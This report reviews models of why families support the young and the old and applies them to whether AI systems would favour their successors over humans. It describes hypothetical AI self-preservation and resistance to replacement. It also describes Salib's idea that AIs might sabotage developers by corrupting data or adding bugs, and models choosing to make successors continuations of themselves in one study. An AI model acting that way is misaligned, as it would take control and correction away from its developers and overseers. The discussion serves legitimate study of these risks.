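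In a species that gives its young nothing after birth, w is 0 and the model reduces to Hamilton's theory. If parents have reached the best balance between the number of offspring and the investment in each, w is 1 and only transfers count.

The theory explains why death rates fall during childhood, which Hamilton's couldn't. Parents who lose a baby have given her little and can try again, whereas a girl who dies at 17 has consumed years of food and returned none of it to anyone. The theory also explains why women live on after menopause, as long as they give more than they take.

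Lee found that the predicted death rates were strikingly close to those of the Ache. He thinks the match is partly a coincidence, because the estimates of food transfers are unreliable and old people also help in other ways.

His simulations are more informative about who has to benefit from sharing for long lives to evolve. He started with simulated foragers who had low death rates at every age and let mutations accumulate for 75,000 years. When families shared food mainly with kin, people evolved to live past their childbearing years. When the whole population pooled its food, they didn't, because a child would get the same meals whether or not her grandmother was alive. The simulations take the observed ages of childbearing and food production as inputs, so they do more to show that these patterns are consistent with long lives than to explain how the patterns arose.

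Lee's theory of ageing also assumes that adults feed the young, which he explains using his work with Cyrus Chu on the value of food at different ages. An extra meal usually does more for growth and survival early in life than later, when food is easier to get. When a parent gives food to her child, the next meal becomes more valuable to her and less valuable to the child, so giving is advantageous until the two values are about equal. Transfers are more likely to evolve when adults live long compared with the time it takes to grow up, when they are much better than juveniles at getting food, and when juveniles turn food into growth efficiently.

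### How much do elders contribute?

*The importance of elders*, the 2022 extension of Hamilton's work, tries to put numbers on what people add through food after they stop having children. The model begins with a group's food ratio E, which is the food it produces divided by the food it needs. A shortage lowers fertility and raises death rates through a multiplier,

Z = E(γ + 1)/(E + γ)

where γ sets how sharply people suffer. If a group produces 80% of what it needs and γ is 0.3, Z is about 0.95, so births fall by 5% and death rates rise by 6%. With γ at 0.9, births fall by 11%.

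The model then works out how much faster the group would grow if people of age x produced a little more food. It multiplies the result by r_x, their average relatedness to the group, and by k, the probability that people follow the sharing rules. From this come three measures:

- The indirect fitness contribution, Δλ, is what people of one age add to the group's growth through the food they produce.
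- The elasticity is the percentage by which growth would rise if they produced 1% more.
- Productive value is what a person can still expect to add through food over the rest of her life. It is the counterpart of reproductive value, which counts births.

By age 40, hunter-gatherer women have made 92% of their contribution through births but only 55% of their contribution through food. People over 50 make almost a quarter of the food contribution, although they are only 11% of the population. Among chimpanzees, which feed themselves from about age 5 and produce little surplus, those over 50 make 2% of the food contribution.

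These figures overstate what an old woman's survival is worth to her family. They measure what the group would lose if people her age stopped producing food but kept eating. A woman who eats everything she gathers therefore counts as contributing, even though her relatives would have just as much food without her. Lee's T(a) avoids this problem by counting only what people give beyond what they receive.

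The results also depend heavily on how closely related group members are (r_x) and how often they share (k). If the whole group were as closely related as parents and children and everyone always shared, a woman's food production between ages 50 and 80 would be worth as much as having three to five more children. With average relatedness of 0.2 and people sharing half the time, which is closer to real foraging groups, it is worth 0.7 or 0.8 of a child.

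Elders can also teach. In one calculation, pupils get ten years of instruction from the age of 10 and learn to find food twice as fast. If teachers give up little by teaching, sharing is perfect and everyone is closely related, the group's yearly growth rises from 1% to between 1.06% and 1.12%. This small increase reflects only the extra food and leaves out other benefits, such as a grandmother's knowledge of where to find water in a drought.

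An elder's value can even turn negative. *Inclusive fitness forces of selection in an age-structured population* (Roper, Green and colleagues, 2023) models groups of fixed size, in which a young animal can settle only when an older one dies. Selection keeps old individuals alive past their last offspring if they still help relatives. At the last age at which they could help anyone, selection favours their death, because it frees a place for a young relative. This result depends on the fixed number of places, and a human camp can usually take in another person. Still, old people have value in these models only through what they do for the young.

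### Can help for the old evolve?

Lee argues that children who repaid their elderly parents would be giving them food that could have gone to their own offspring. He says such repayment doesn't occur in nature, although it does in farming and industrial societies.

Lee and Chu describe one way food could come to flow from young to old. A grandmother first takes over some of the child care so her daughter can spend more time finding food. She then stops having children of her own, and finally stops foraging and lives on what her daughter brings home. Both women end up with more descendants than if each had done everything herself. Lee finds some ethnographic support for this among the oldest foragers, and it may describe some of the old Tsimane women who received food from their grown children. But because the grandmother provides care while she receives food, counting only calories would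 overstate how much the arrangement favors the old.

This can't explain why people nurse a dying father who will never look after a child again. *An evolutionary perspective on kin care directed up the generations* points out that people commonly care for old relatives, even in hunter-gatherer societies, and that evolutionary researchers have seldom studied why. People may do this because the attachment that keeps a small child close to her parents lasts for life. Selection would have little chance to remove that attachment if caring for a frail parent were usually brief and took little effort, but nobody has shown that it was.

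### Becker's altruistic parent

The economist Gary Becker modelled a parent who cares about her own consumption and also, usually somewhat less, about her child's. A simple version gives the parent the goal of maximising

log(own consumption) + a × log(child's consumption)

where a is the weight she puts on the child. The logarithm means that an extra meal matters less to someone who already has plenty. She gives until the child consumes a times as much as she does.

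In a hypothetical family, a parent and her grown son have 100 units of income between them, and a is two thirds. She wants 60 for herself and 40 for him. If he earns 20, she gives him 20. If he earns 30, she gives him 10. If he earns 40 or more, she gives him nothing.

Suppose the son is also altruistic but puts a weight of only one half on his mother. He wants her to have 33, so he sends money only when her income falls below that. She sends him money when his income falls below 40. If neither income is below its threshold, no money moves. In the model, a downward preference is this difference between the thresholds, and it can exist even in a family where most of the money goes up because the mother is poor.

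The model takes as given the weights that parents and children put on each other. An evolutionary account can explain why parents put more weight on children than children put on parents.

Some of the apparent generosity may be a loan, as when parents pay for schooling and expect support later. Mason and Lee describe a public version of this idea, which comes from Becker and Kevin Murphy. Parents who cannot make a child repay them may pay for too little schooling. A government can solve this by taxing parents to pay for schools and later taxing the children to pay for the parents' pensions. On this view, public pensions are partly repayment for public education, and someone who studied pensions alone would mistake that repayment for a gift to the old.

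### Why would the young pay the old?

Samuelson's model, the basis of the arrow test, starts from a society without any lasting goods, so workers can't store food for retirement. They can't save by lending either, because everyone wants to lend in middle life and nobody is suitable to borrow. An old person, for example, would die before the debt fell due.

Samuelson's solution is a social contract in which workers support today's old people, and the next generation of workers supports them when they grow old. With 150 workers and 100 old people, if each worker gives 2 units, each old person gets 3. A worker who gives 2 and later gets 3 earns a return of 50%, because each generation is 50% larger than the last. If the next generation is only two thirds the size of hers, she gets back 1.33. More generally, as Mason and Lee explain, the return equals the growth rate of total income, and this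 applies to families as much as to pension schemes.

A selfish worker would still do best by paying nothing and collecting later, so the contract needs a rule that those who don't pay don't receive. It also works only if people expect it to continue. If everyone knew which generation would be the last, that generation's workers would have no reason to pay. The generation before would then expect nothing and refuse as well, and so on back to the first.

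The downward chain of transfers that Lee describes is sturdier than Samuelson's, in which workers have to trust people who aren't born yet to support them. A mother who feeds her daughter doesn't need anybody to repay her. If she cares about the daughter herself, feeding her makes sense even if the daughter never has children, though natural selection wouldn't reward it.

### Bequests and family rules

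Mason and Lee describe the economist Donald Cox's idea that parents may give their grown children money in exchange for care or attention. A bequest can serve the same purpose, though many bequests are accidental. A widow who owns a house may get more visits while she can still change her will, and more still if she has two children who each know the other could inherit. She has much less to bargain with if she has given everything away or has only one possible heir.

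Alessandro Cigno showed that a family could support both its young and its old without affection or property. Its members follow a rule he calls a family constitution. Working adults must support their children and their parents, unless the parents broke the rule when they were working. Someone who neglects her mother gives her own children permission to neglect her. Selfish people will obey if they expect to get more from their children than they would by saving the money they spend on their children and parents.

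Banks and pensions can therefore undermine the rule. Once people have a better way of providing for old age, they no longer need to follow it, and they also have less reason to have children. Cigno's model thus treats children as insurance, as Caldwell did, but also explains why they would support their parents.

Cox and Oded Stark suggested a less formal way of securing support, which they called the demonstration effect. Adults help their parents partly so that their own children will see them do it and learn to do the same. A man with this motive should take his daughter along when he visits his mother, and prefer visits to bank transfers that the girl never sees. He should also do more for his mother while his daughter is young enough to learn from him.

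### When the old are needy and the young are well off

These models often predict the same thing in ordinary circumstances, because most parents are richer than their small children. Their predictions differ more clearly when the old become poor and the young prosper.

| Explanation | Prediction when the old are needy and the young are well off |
|---|---|
| Hamilton's rule with reproductive value | Less help goes down, because it does the young less good. Help goes up mainly if the old still help younger relatives. |
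| Becker's altruism | Less help goes down. More goes up if the children care about their parents. |
| Samuelson's contract | The old receive what the contract provides, which depends on how many workers there are and what they earn. |
| Exchange for a bequest | The old have less to offer, so they get less attention. |
| Cigno's family rules | Support stays at the amount set by the rule, unless the young find a better way to save and abandon it. |
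| Cox and Stark's demonstration effect | Adults with children who are watching help their parents most, whether or not they will inherit anything. |

Within families, the data fit Becker's altruism model best. In the surveys, parents who were ill or poor received more help, whereas richer parents should have received more if children were mainly working for a bequest. In Jensen's South African study, children also sent their parents less as the parents' pensions grew. Mason and Lee note that if people gave only in exchange for something, a change in public policy wouldn't alter what they gave.

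The size of the effect Jensen found isn't surprising either. The invented son who puts a weight of one half on his mother would cut his gift by two thirds of any increase in her income. The average cut Jensen found, 0.25 to 0.30 rand per extra rand, is roughly what we would expect if 40% of pensioners had such a son and the rest had children who sent nothing. Many other combinations would fit equally well, so this calculation can check whether altruism could produce the result, but it can't measure altruism.

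Need alone doesn't explain who gets help. *Matrilateral bias of grandparental investment in grandchildren* tested whether grandparents do more for grandchildren who have had a hard start in life. Paternal grandparents did less for these grandchildren than for others, and maternal grandparents did about the same. The results were of borderline statistical significance, but they are the opposite of what simple altruism predicts. They fit the evolutionary view that help goes where it is expected to produce more descendants.

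*Predictors of Grandparental Investment Decisions in Contemporary Europe* found that grandparents invest more in biological grandchildren, which also supports kin selection. But according to the article, the same result could support an exchange theory, because relatives may be more likely to return the help.

The two theories of learned or enforced support don't easily explain why people without children help their parents. A childless woman has nobody to set an example for and nobody to punish her in old age, so under either theory she has no reason to help her mother. Yet several studies found that people without children gave their parents more than people with children did. They may have more time, and the comparison doesn't show that family rules never matter. Grundy and Henretta's American results are mixed, and only the extra help from married women with a child under 25 is what Cox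 and Stark would expect.

Samuelson's model is about whole generations, and it fits compulsory public pensions much better than families. It doesn't explain why parents feed children, because it leaves out childhood.

No single model explains support for both the young and the old. Evolved affection is the most plausible explanation of why parents give so much to small children, who can't bargain or sign a contract. Support for the old seems to need several explanations, including affection, expected help in return and the state's power to tax.

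### What each explanation needs

Before we apply an explanation to other cases, such as AI systems that build their successors, we need to check that its conditions hold there. Some conditions are easy to overlook because every human family meets them.

Ageing is one reason care runs to the young. If people never aged and kept having children at the same rate, a woman's mother would have at least as much reproductive value as her daughter, and probably more, because the daughter might die before growing up. For an equal gain in survival, Hamilton's rule would then favour helping the mother.

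Most explanations of upward support assume that people expect to depend on their successors. That expectation can also lead a selfish person to give to the young, as when parents pay for schooling in the hope of a return. The evolutionary models don't assume it, and neither does Becker's, which assumes only that the giver cares about the recipient.

| Explanation | Genes shared with offspring | Ageing and death | Children who begin helpless | Higher returns on investing in the young | Dependence on one's own successors |
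|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's rule with reproductive value | Needed | Needed | Strengthens it | Needed | Not needed |
| Lee's transfer theory | Needed | Needs death, and explains ageing | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Becker's altruistic parent | Not needed | Not needed | Strengthens it | Strengthens it | Not needed |
| Parental loan for schooling | Not needed | Needed | Needed, since the child can't pay | Needed | Needed |
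| Samuelson's contract | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Exchange for a bequest | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Cigno's family rules | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Cox and Stark's demonstration effect | Not needed | Needed | Needs only children who learn by watching | Not needed | Needed |

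## Arguments on whether AI would put its own successors before its human makers

Anyone who thinks of AI systems as humanity's children has some reason to worry about how human children behave. The worry has three steps:

1. AI systems are humanity's offspring.
2. Offspring spend more on their own offspring than on their parents, and put them first when they can't help both.
3. AI systems will therefore spend on their successors what humans hoped to receive.

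The writers discussed below compare AI systems with children, mothers or the people who support retirees. None of them uses data on transfers to argue whether AI would put its successors before its makers, or tries to show that measurements of human families apply to machines.

### Mind children and a pension for humanity

The comparison of AI with offspring was originally meant to reassure. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that humanity would give way to its "artificial progeny". In extracts on the website organism.earth, he compares the machines of the time to newborns that need constant parental care. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he writes, they will pass human culture from one generation to the next without us.

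In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his later book *Robot*, Moravec calls the machines our best hope for a long-term future and says we should bow out when we can no longer contribute. He expects humans to have a comfortable retirement first. He argues that just as some children can be convinced to care for elderly parents, we could induce "tame" superintelligences to support us "for a while".

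With those two qualifications, he concedes much of the worry. Human children treat their parents somewhat better than he suggests, since at least half of the married women in Grundy and Henretta's surveys helped a parent or parent-in-law. But the surveys don't show whom they would have put first.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took up Moravec's phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), answering yes, "but they will be our children". He expected people to replace their worn-out parts, including their brains, until they had become machines themselves, so he saw little point in separating "us" from "them". People who become machines may not need other machines to look after them, but those who stay biological still will.

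Minsky says natural selection may favour offspring that don't have to compete with living parents. One species of octopus starves to death after spawning because it stops eating, but it lives twice as long if someone removes a certain gland. Humans and elephants are exceptions because their young learn so much from the old. Minsky doesn't apply this to machines and their makers, but a pessimist could say that machines would keep us only while we had something to teach them.

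As a more practical plan than relying on gratitude, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) proposes that governments tax fully automated companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Moravec told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that this could develop step by step, because American Social Security would soon need a subsidy from general revenues anyway.

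Under the plan only humans vote, and their main political task is to protect their benefits. The companies obey because their software contains the law, including human rights and rules that make them act together against any company that breaks the law. Humans can take only a limited amount, since communities that tax too heavily will drive the companies away.

These pensions would be compulsory public transfers, so they wouldn't show whom a robot company would favour if it could choose. The plan could work even if AI systems were inclined to put their successors first, for as long as humans controlled the rules.

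### Do the conditions of the human pattern hold?

Models of why people favour the young rely on shared genes, ageing, helpless children, higher returns on investing in the young, and sometimes people expecting to depend on their successors. Most of these conditions hold in a typical human family, but few clearly hold for an AI system and its successor.

**Shared genes.** A successor may have much of its predecessor's code and training data, but resemblance alone doesn't produce care. Genes that made parents help their children became common because the children they helped survived and carried those genes. Developers choose which AI systems to copy, and they would probably drop one that they caught using its customers' computing time to help its successor. Ant colonies, in which sterile workers look after the queen, may be a closer comparison, and Moravec cites worker insects as a natural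 precedent for robots that enjoy serving. Humans are a little like the queen, but only as long as they, rather than machines, decide which systems get built.

**Ageing and death.** A computer file doesn't age, so an AI system could in principle run indefinitely. Its owners may prefer a newer system and stop running the old one when it becomes obsolete, but that gives the old system no reason to share their preference. If people never aged, Hamilton's rule would give them no general reason to help a daughter before a mother.

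**Helpless children.** A human child depends on others for food for nearly twenty years. A new AI system takes a great deal of computing to create, but it can then start work at once, without years of care from its predecessor to keep it alive. Humans would be the ones who needed help if they lived alongside machines far more capable than any person.

The condition that investing in the young brings higher returns could well hold for AI. An hour of computing used to design a better system may achieve more than an hour of the old system's ordinary work. But what counts as a return may be different for an AI than for an animal. Hamilton's rule measures returns in descendants, so a surviving daughter is a return in her own right. A system that aims to cure human diseases, however, has reason to build a successor only if doing so leads to more cures.

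**Dependence on successors.** Parents may pay for their children's schooling because they expect support in old age. An AI system that expects no old age lacks this motive to invest in its successors. It also lacks this motive to uphold a rule that the young must support the old, unless it expects successors to overtake it and wants to keep running.

Even if humans had priority, most resources could still go to successors because investing in them brings higher returns. An AI system that cared only about people might spend 90% of its computing on better successors for decades, much as Aquinas's farmer saves for his son but would feed his mother first in a famine.

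This kind of patience could leave humans with nothing. Suppose a system has 100 units to give to humans, and every unit it invests in a successor becomes 1.5 units in the next generation. It can always give humans more by waiting, so it keeps investing. If every later system reasons the same way, humans never receive anything, even though every system in the chain cared only about them. To prevent this, the system's designers would have to make it care about when humans receive help as well as how much.

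### The argument from stable goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are the best-known proponents of the argument that a capable AI system would try to preserve its goals. Such a system would judge any plan, including a plan to build a successor, by its current goals. A successor with different goals would usually do less to achieve its builder's goals, so the system would have a reason to give its successor the same ones.

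An AI system whose goal is to keep a town's water clean could build a successor with the same goal, or one whose goal is to have as many computers as possible. It would build the first, because that would be better for the water. In this argument, a successor is a tool and has no claim of its own on the old system's resources. A system that aimed at human welfare would therefore build successors with the same aim, and humans would come first in every generation.

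If the argument is right, it applies to bad goals as much as to good ones. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an AI may well want to change itself, but not necessarily in ways we would like. Some people become kinder as they learn more, but a serial killer who became smarter and more disciplined might only get better at killing.

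The first system's goal therefore matters a great deal, and developers may not know what it is. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world. It needed a key for each chest, and in training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to pick up every key. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were worthless, because it had learned to value collecting keys, which had only been correlated with the reward.

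The same could happen with human welfare. If developers reward a system whenever its users say it has helped them, it may learn to value favourable reports. Successors that shared this goal would be very good at getting them, and people might be no better off. In this case, humans would lose out even though no system had preferred its successor to them.

Copying a goal can also create a conflict. Salib, a law professor, notes that developers usually reward a system for what it does itself, so it may learn a goal that refers to itself. If a system's goal is to maximise the metal it bends, an exact copy's goal will be to maximise the metal the copy bends, and the two will compete for metal. A system that learned to please its users could also conflict with a copy that had different users.

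### Checking successors, and drift

A system with the right goal still has to make sure that its successor shares that goal. In a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised system that acts only when it can prove that the action meets its goal. The system can't work through all of a successor's future decisions in advance, so to build one that follows the same policy, it would have to accept as a general rule that anything the successor proves is true.

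Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes it hard for an AI that relies on formal proofs to trust its successors. A consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, so it can't prove that a successor with the same reasoning is reliable either. It can do this for a successor that uses a weaker set of axioms, but that successor would need an even weaker one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored partial solutions. Today's AI systems don't act on formal proofs, so the theorem doesn't rule out their building successors they have good reason to trust.

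Salib argues that an AI would have difficulty passing its goals on to a successor, because the goals it picks up in training are spread across billions of numbers that it would find as hard to interpret as humans do. It could copy the formula its developers used to reward it, but a successor trained on the same formula might learn a different goal.

If checks are imperfect, small risks add up over many generations. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance that a chain of successors still has its original aim, assuming each generation has the same independent chance of keeping it.

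| Chance that each generation keeps the aim | After 5 generations | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

If each generation has a 95% chance of preserving the aim, only about 36% of chains keep it for 20 generations. For 90% of chains to keep it that long, each generation would need a success rate of about 99.5%.

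The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. Later systems may be better at checking their successors, which would make the true figures higher. Or every generation may use a test that misses the same situation, so that the chains do well until that situation arises and then all fail together. The table also assumes that nobody repairs a lost aim. A system that has lost its aim won't try to restore it, but humans might. If they noticed and corrected half of all losses before the next generation, the 36% would rise to about 60%.

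Drift is random in this calculation, but competition could push it in one direction. Moravec expected machines that left Earth to have a "constitution" of basic principles that changed rarely but evolved as the more effective versions spread. He expected the laws that humans had built in to matter less as the machines redesigned themselves far from human voters and taxes.

Suppose two lines of machines start out the same size. One gives no resources to humans and grows by 50% each generation, while the other supports humans and grows by 40%. The line that supports humans would shrink from half of all machines to about a fifth after 20 generations, and to 3% after 50. This kind of natural selection would supply the condition missing today, because designs that favoured their successors would spread at the expense of designs that favoured us.

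But humans wouldn't necessarily be poor. After 20 generations the supportive line is more than 800 times its original size, so it could give humans far more than it did at the start. This assumes that the other line leaves it alone, but Moravec thought that machines in space that failed to keep up would probably be eaten by their neighbours. He also thought that reputation would matter a lot among beings that live indefinitely, so trustworthy machines would do better than cheats. But a good reputation among machines might not require being good to humans.

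### Successors as rivals

Salib doubts that an AI would want to build a better successor at all. The usual case for fearing AI is that a highly capable system may have goals that conflict with ours, and that almost any goal gives it reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Salib accepts this argument and points out that it applies to an AI's position too. A more capable system with different goals would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that AI threatens us. (He says that talk of AI "fearing" things can be read as metaphor, because his argument needs only that it acts accordingly.)

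His example continues the story of the metal-bender. Developers reward a system for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into the right shape. It then builds a more capable system and trains it with the same rewards, but the new system discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting instead. The new system makes more paper clips, but by its predecessor's values it is a dangerous failure because it will use up metal needed for bending.

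Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: making the improvements, recognising their danger, and passing its goals on to the improved version. Salib argues that recognising the danger is the easiest and passing on goals the hardest. He reasons that most people can follow the argument that self-improvement is dangerous, but few can advance the state of the art in AI. He therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would prefer to stop improving themselves until they could control the new system's goals, which would give humans time to solve that problem first.

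During that pause, the third step of the worry would fail, because an AI wouldn't spend its resources on a successor it feared. But the pause might not last, because an AI that could pass on its goals reliably would have no reason to hold back. Salib remarks in a footnote that it might gladly accept replacement by a perfectly aligned system. Such an AI would put its goals before both itself and its successor, so how humans fared would still depend on what those goals were.

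There are several good objections to the prediction of a pause, the most obvious being that AI developers may build the successors anyway. Salib acknowledges this but suggests that capable AIs might try to stop the developers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. He also thinks AIs could cooperate more easily than people can, because there may be few of them and they may be able to inspect each other's code.

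Another objection is that some improvements, such as running the same system on more processors, carry little risk. Salib answers that adding processors might require visible projects, such as building a chip factory, and that a mind running far faster might develop new priorities. The first answer is weak if the system can rent existing computers.

A system might also try improving itself a little and reverting if its goals changed. In a shorter version of his argument, Salib replies that a successor with new goals would want to keep them. This reply is convincing if the successor decides whether to revert, but less so if the old system keeps running and controls whether the new one runs.

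The most worrying objection for humans is that the AIs held back by Salib's reasoning may be the ones we would most want to have successors. A simple goal is probably easier to pass on than a complicated one, and human welfare is very complicated. A careful system that wanted people to flourish might therefore hesitate for years, while one that wanted to make as many copies of itself as possible went ahead. A system that didn't care about preserving its goals would have even less reason to wait.

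### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants developers to give AI maternal instincts, which would put humans in the position of the child. He told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He therefore doesn't expect humans to keep them submissive. He bases this proposal on the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother.

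Hinton told Zhao (2025) in an interview that he had held this view for only a few months. He argued that evolution has wired mothers to protect their babies, so a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he added that evolution put "a huge amount of work" into letting the baby control the mother.

Moravec anticipated the idea when he listed self-sacrificing mothers and worker insects as natural examples of beings that willingly serve others. He also expected superintelligent companies to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers", which he presented as a side effect of good customer service.

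Hinton's proposal is attractive because human parents do so much for small children. Evolution gave mothers these instincts because babies grow up and have babies of their own. Humans looked after by AI would never grow up in this sense. They would be more like a dying parent, who will never give anything back. People often look after dying parents well, but with much less help from natural selection. Designers would have to build these instincts into AI themselves, and Hinton said he didn't know how to do this technically, according to Entrepreneur.

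Hinton's comparison also doesn't settle whether an AI mother would put humans first if she built a successor and regarded it as another child. One answer is that the successor wouldn't need mothering, so she would build it to help care for humans. This is the argument from stable goals again, and Hinton used it himself when he said that most of these caring systems wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. But that may not be enough to protect us if the systems that would get rid of it grow faster.

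One critic, writing for TechCentral.ie, calls the idea sexist, though not necessarily in intent. Fathers also give their children a great deal, so the argument would work equally well with "parental instincts".

The loss of control is a more serious objection. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but it doesn't choose where the family lives. Hinton accepts some of this. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying we need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because you can fire an assistant and "you can't fire your mother". He means that a system we could dismiss is a poor model for one more intelligent than we are. But if nobody can fire the mother, nobody can correct her when she is wrong about what is good for us, so people would have little say in their care even if the AI mother were a success.

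### Law and property instead of affection

The economist Robin Hanson argues that humans should plan for capable machines much as people plan for retirement. Retirees rely mostly on their houses, shares and pension rights, rather than on the affection of younger workers in general. The law protects this property even though the workers could overpower its owners. Workers leave it alone partly because the same laws protect their own property. If AI systems traded with each other under laws that also covered humans, they would have a similar reason to respect what we owned.

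Moravec's robot pension is a public transfer, which lasts only as long as governments can collect the tax that funds it. A woman who lives on dividends from a robot company receives no transfer. She covers her consumption from assets, as older Americans largely do, and does not depend on a machine putting her before its successor. Moravec noted that automation can replace workers but that owners remain owners unless they sell. He also cited a suggestion by the engineer James Albus that every citizen should receive shares in trusts that own automated industries.

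The proposal helps only people who own something before their work loses its value, so they would have to receive the shares early. It would also leave humans dependent on machines. As with state and private pensions, people would live on what others, in this case machines, were producing at the time, and their claims would be worth only what those producers honoured.

In AXRP's episode *44* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib argues for giving AI systems a stake in the same laws by letting them make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who unreasonably interferes with these rights. He assumes that their goals partly conflict with ours, so he doesn't rely on their caring about us. He thinks that how they treat us will depend on how we treat them. A system that could earn and keep resources legally would have something to lose if the law broke down.

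The main objection is that law may not protect the weaker side when the gap in power is very large. Young workers can't easily rob the old, because the old vote, have younger relatives who would object, and can call the police. Humans would have none of this protection if machines ran the police and could ignore elections. Machines could also protect each other's property but not that of humans, as colonial settlers often enforced strict property rights among themselves on land they had taken from others.

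Workers also expect to be old one day, so robbing today's retirees would weaken their own future claims. An AI system will never become a human, but it might expect a more capable successor to overtake it, as Salib suggests, and want laws that protect whoever has been overtaken. Those laws would help us only if they covered humans as well as outdated machines, and an AI could try to secure protection for the machines alone.

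## What is observed of AI systems dealing with successor models and with people

No published study seems to have measured whether an AI system prefers its successors to the people who made it. A direct test would give the system a limited resource, say 100 hours of computing, to use on either improving its successor or helping people, with equal benefit either way. The experimenters would then repeat the test, replacing the successor with an equally useful system from another company. If the AI system gave people less only when the alternative was its own successor, that would be good evidence that it favours its successor and doesn't just believe that AI research is a good use of computing.

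In the most relevant experiment, models were asked how they would set up a successor. Other studies test whether models favour text written by models, or favour the companies and managers they work for. This research matters mainly because AI already does a good deal of the work of building its successors.

### How much AI contributes to its successors

In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

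"Leads" may suggest more independence than Anthropic means by it. The term refers to level 4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself. Anthropic found no area where Claude does this.

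Anthropic rated its own work, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. Generous ratings could have inflated the 26% figure. But if the ratings were equally generous in February, generosity alone wouldn't explain such a large rise since then.

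METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI.

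The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and mostly use AI as a research assistant. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

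Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The progress index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

Anthropic assigns Claude its work on successor models, so the work is not a gift to them, and we can't tell from it what Claude would do if free to choose. Similarly, we can't tell from a worker's legally required pension contributions what the worker would give voluntarily. The 26% figure shows that AI has a growing opportunity to favour its successors, but not that it is inclined to.

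### What models choose when they set up a successor

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, come closest to testing that inclination. They told each model to imagine that, on an operator's instructions, it had built a more capable successor that would replace it. The successor had no goals or preferences yet. The model could make the successor a continuation of itself, have it obey the old model before the operator, or have it follow the operator.

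The researchers questioned five openly available models, then trained variants of each to give different accounts of what "I" refers to. In one variant, "I" meant the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. In others, it meant the running process, the whole model family, the model's goal or its preferences. Each variant learned from 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs, and another AI model checked that none of the pairs expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement. The table gives the percentage of responses for each option, averaged over the five models.

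| What the model learned to call itself | Successor continues the old model | Successor obeys the old model first | Successor follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unmodified) | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Its weights | 11 | 4 | 85 |
| The running process | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| Its model family | 48 | 8 | 43 |
| Its goal | 44 | 10 | 46 |
| Its preferences | 43 | 17 | 41 |

The unmodified models almost always handed the successor to the operator. Variants that identified with something a successor could carry on, such as a goal, did so less than half the time. Variants that identified with their weights or their running process, neither of which a new model can share, behaved much like the unmodified models.

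Hao and Ho say the variants made successors into continuations "against the operator's instruction". That may be too strong, because in their description the operator asks for a successor and the model picks one of three configurations. Still, training a model on statements about what it is can apparently change its choices a lot, even when the statements contain no advice. It would therefore be unwise to treat the 96% as a fixed feature of AI.

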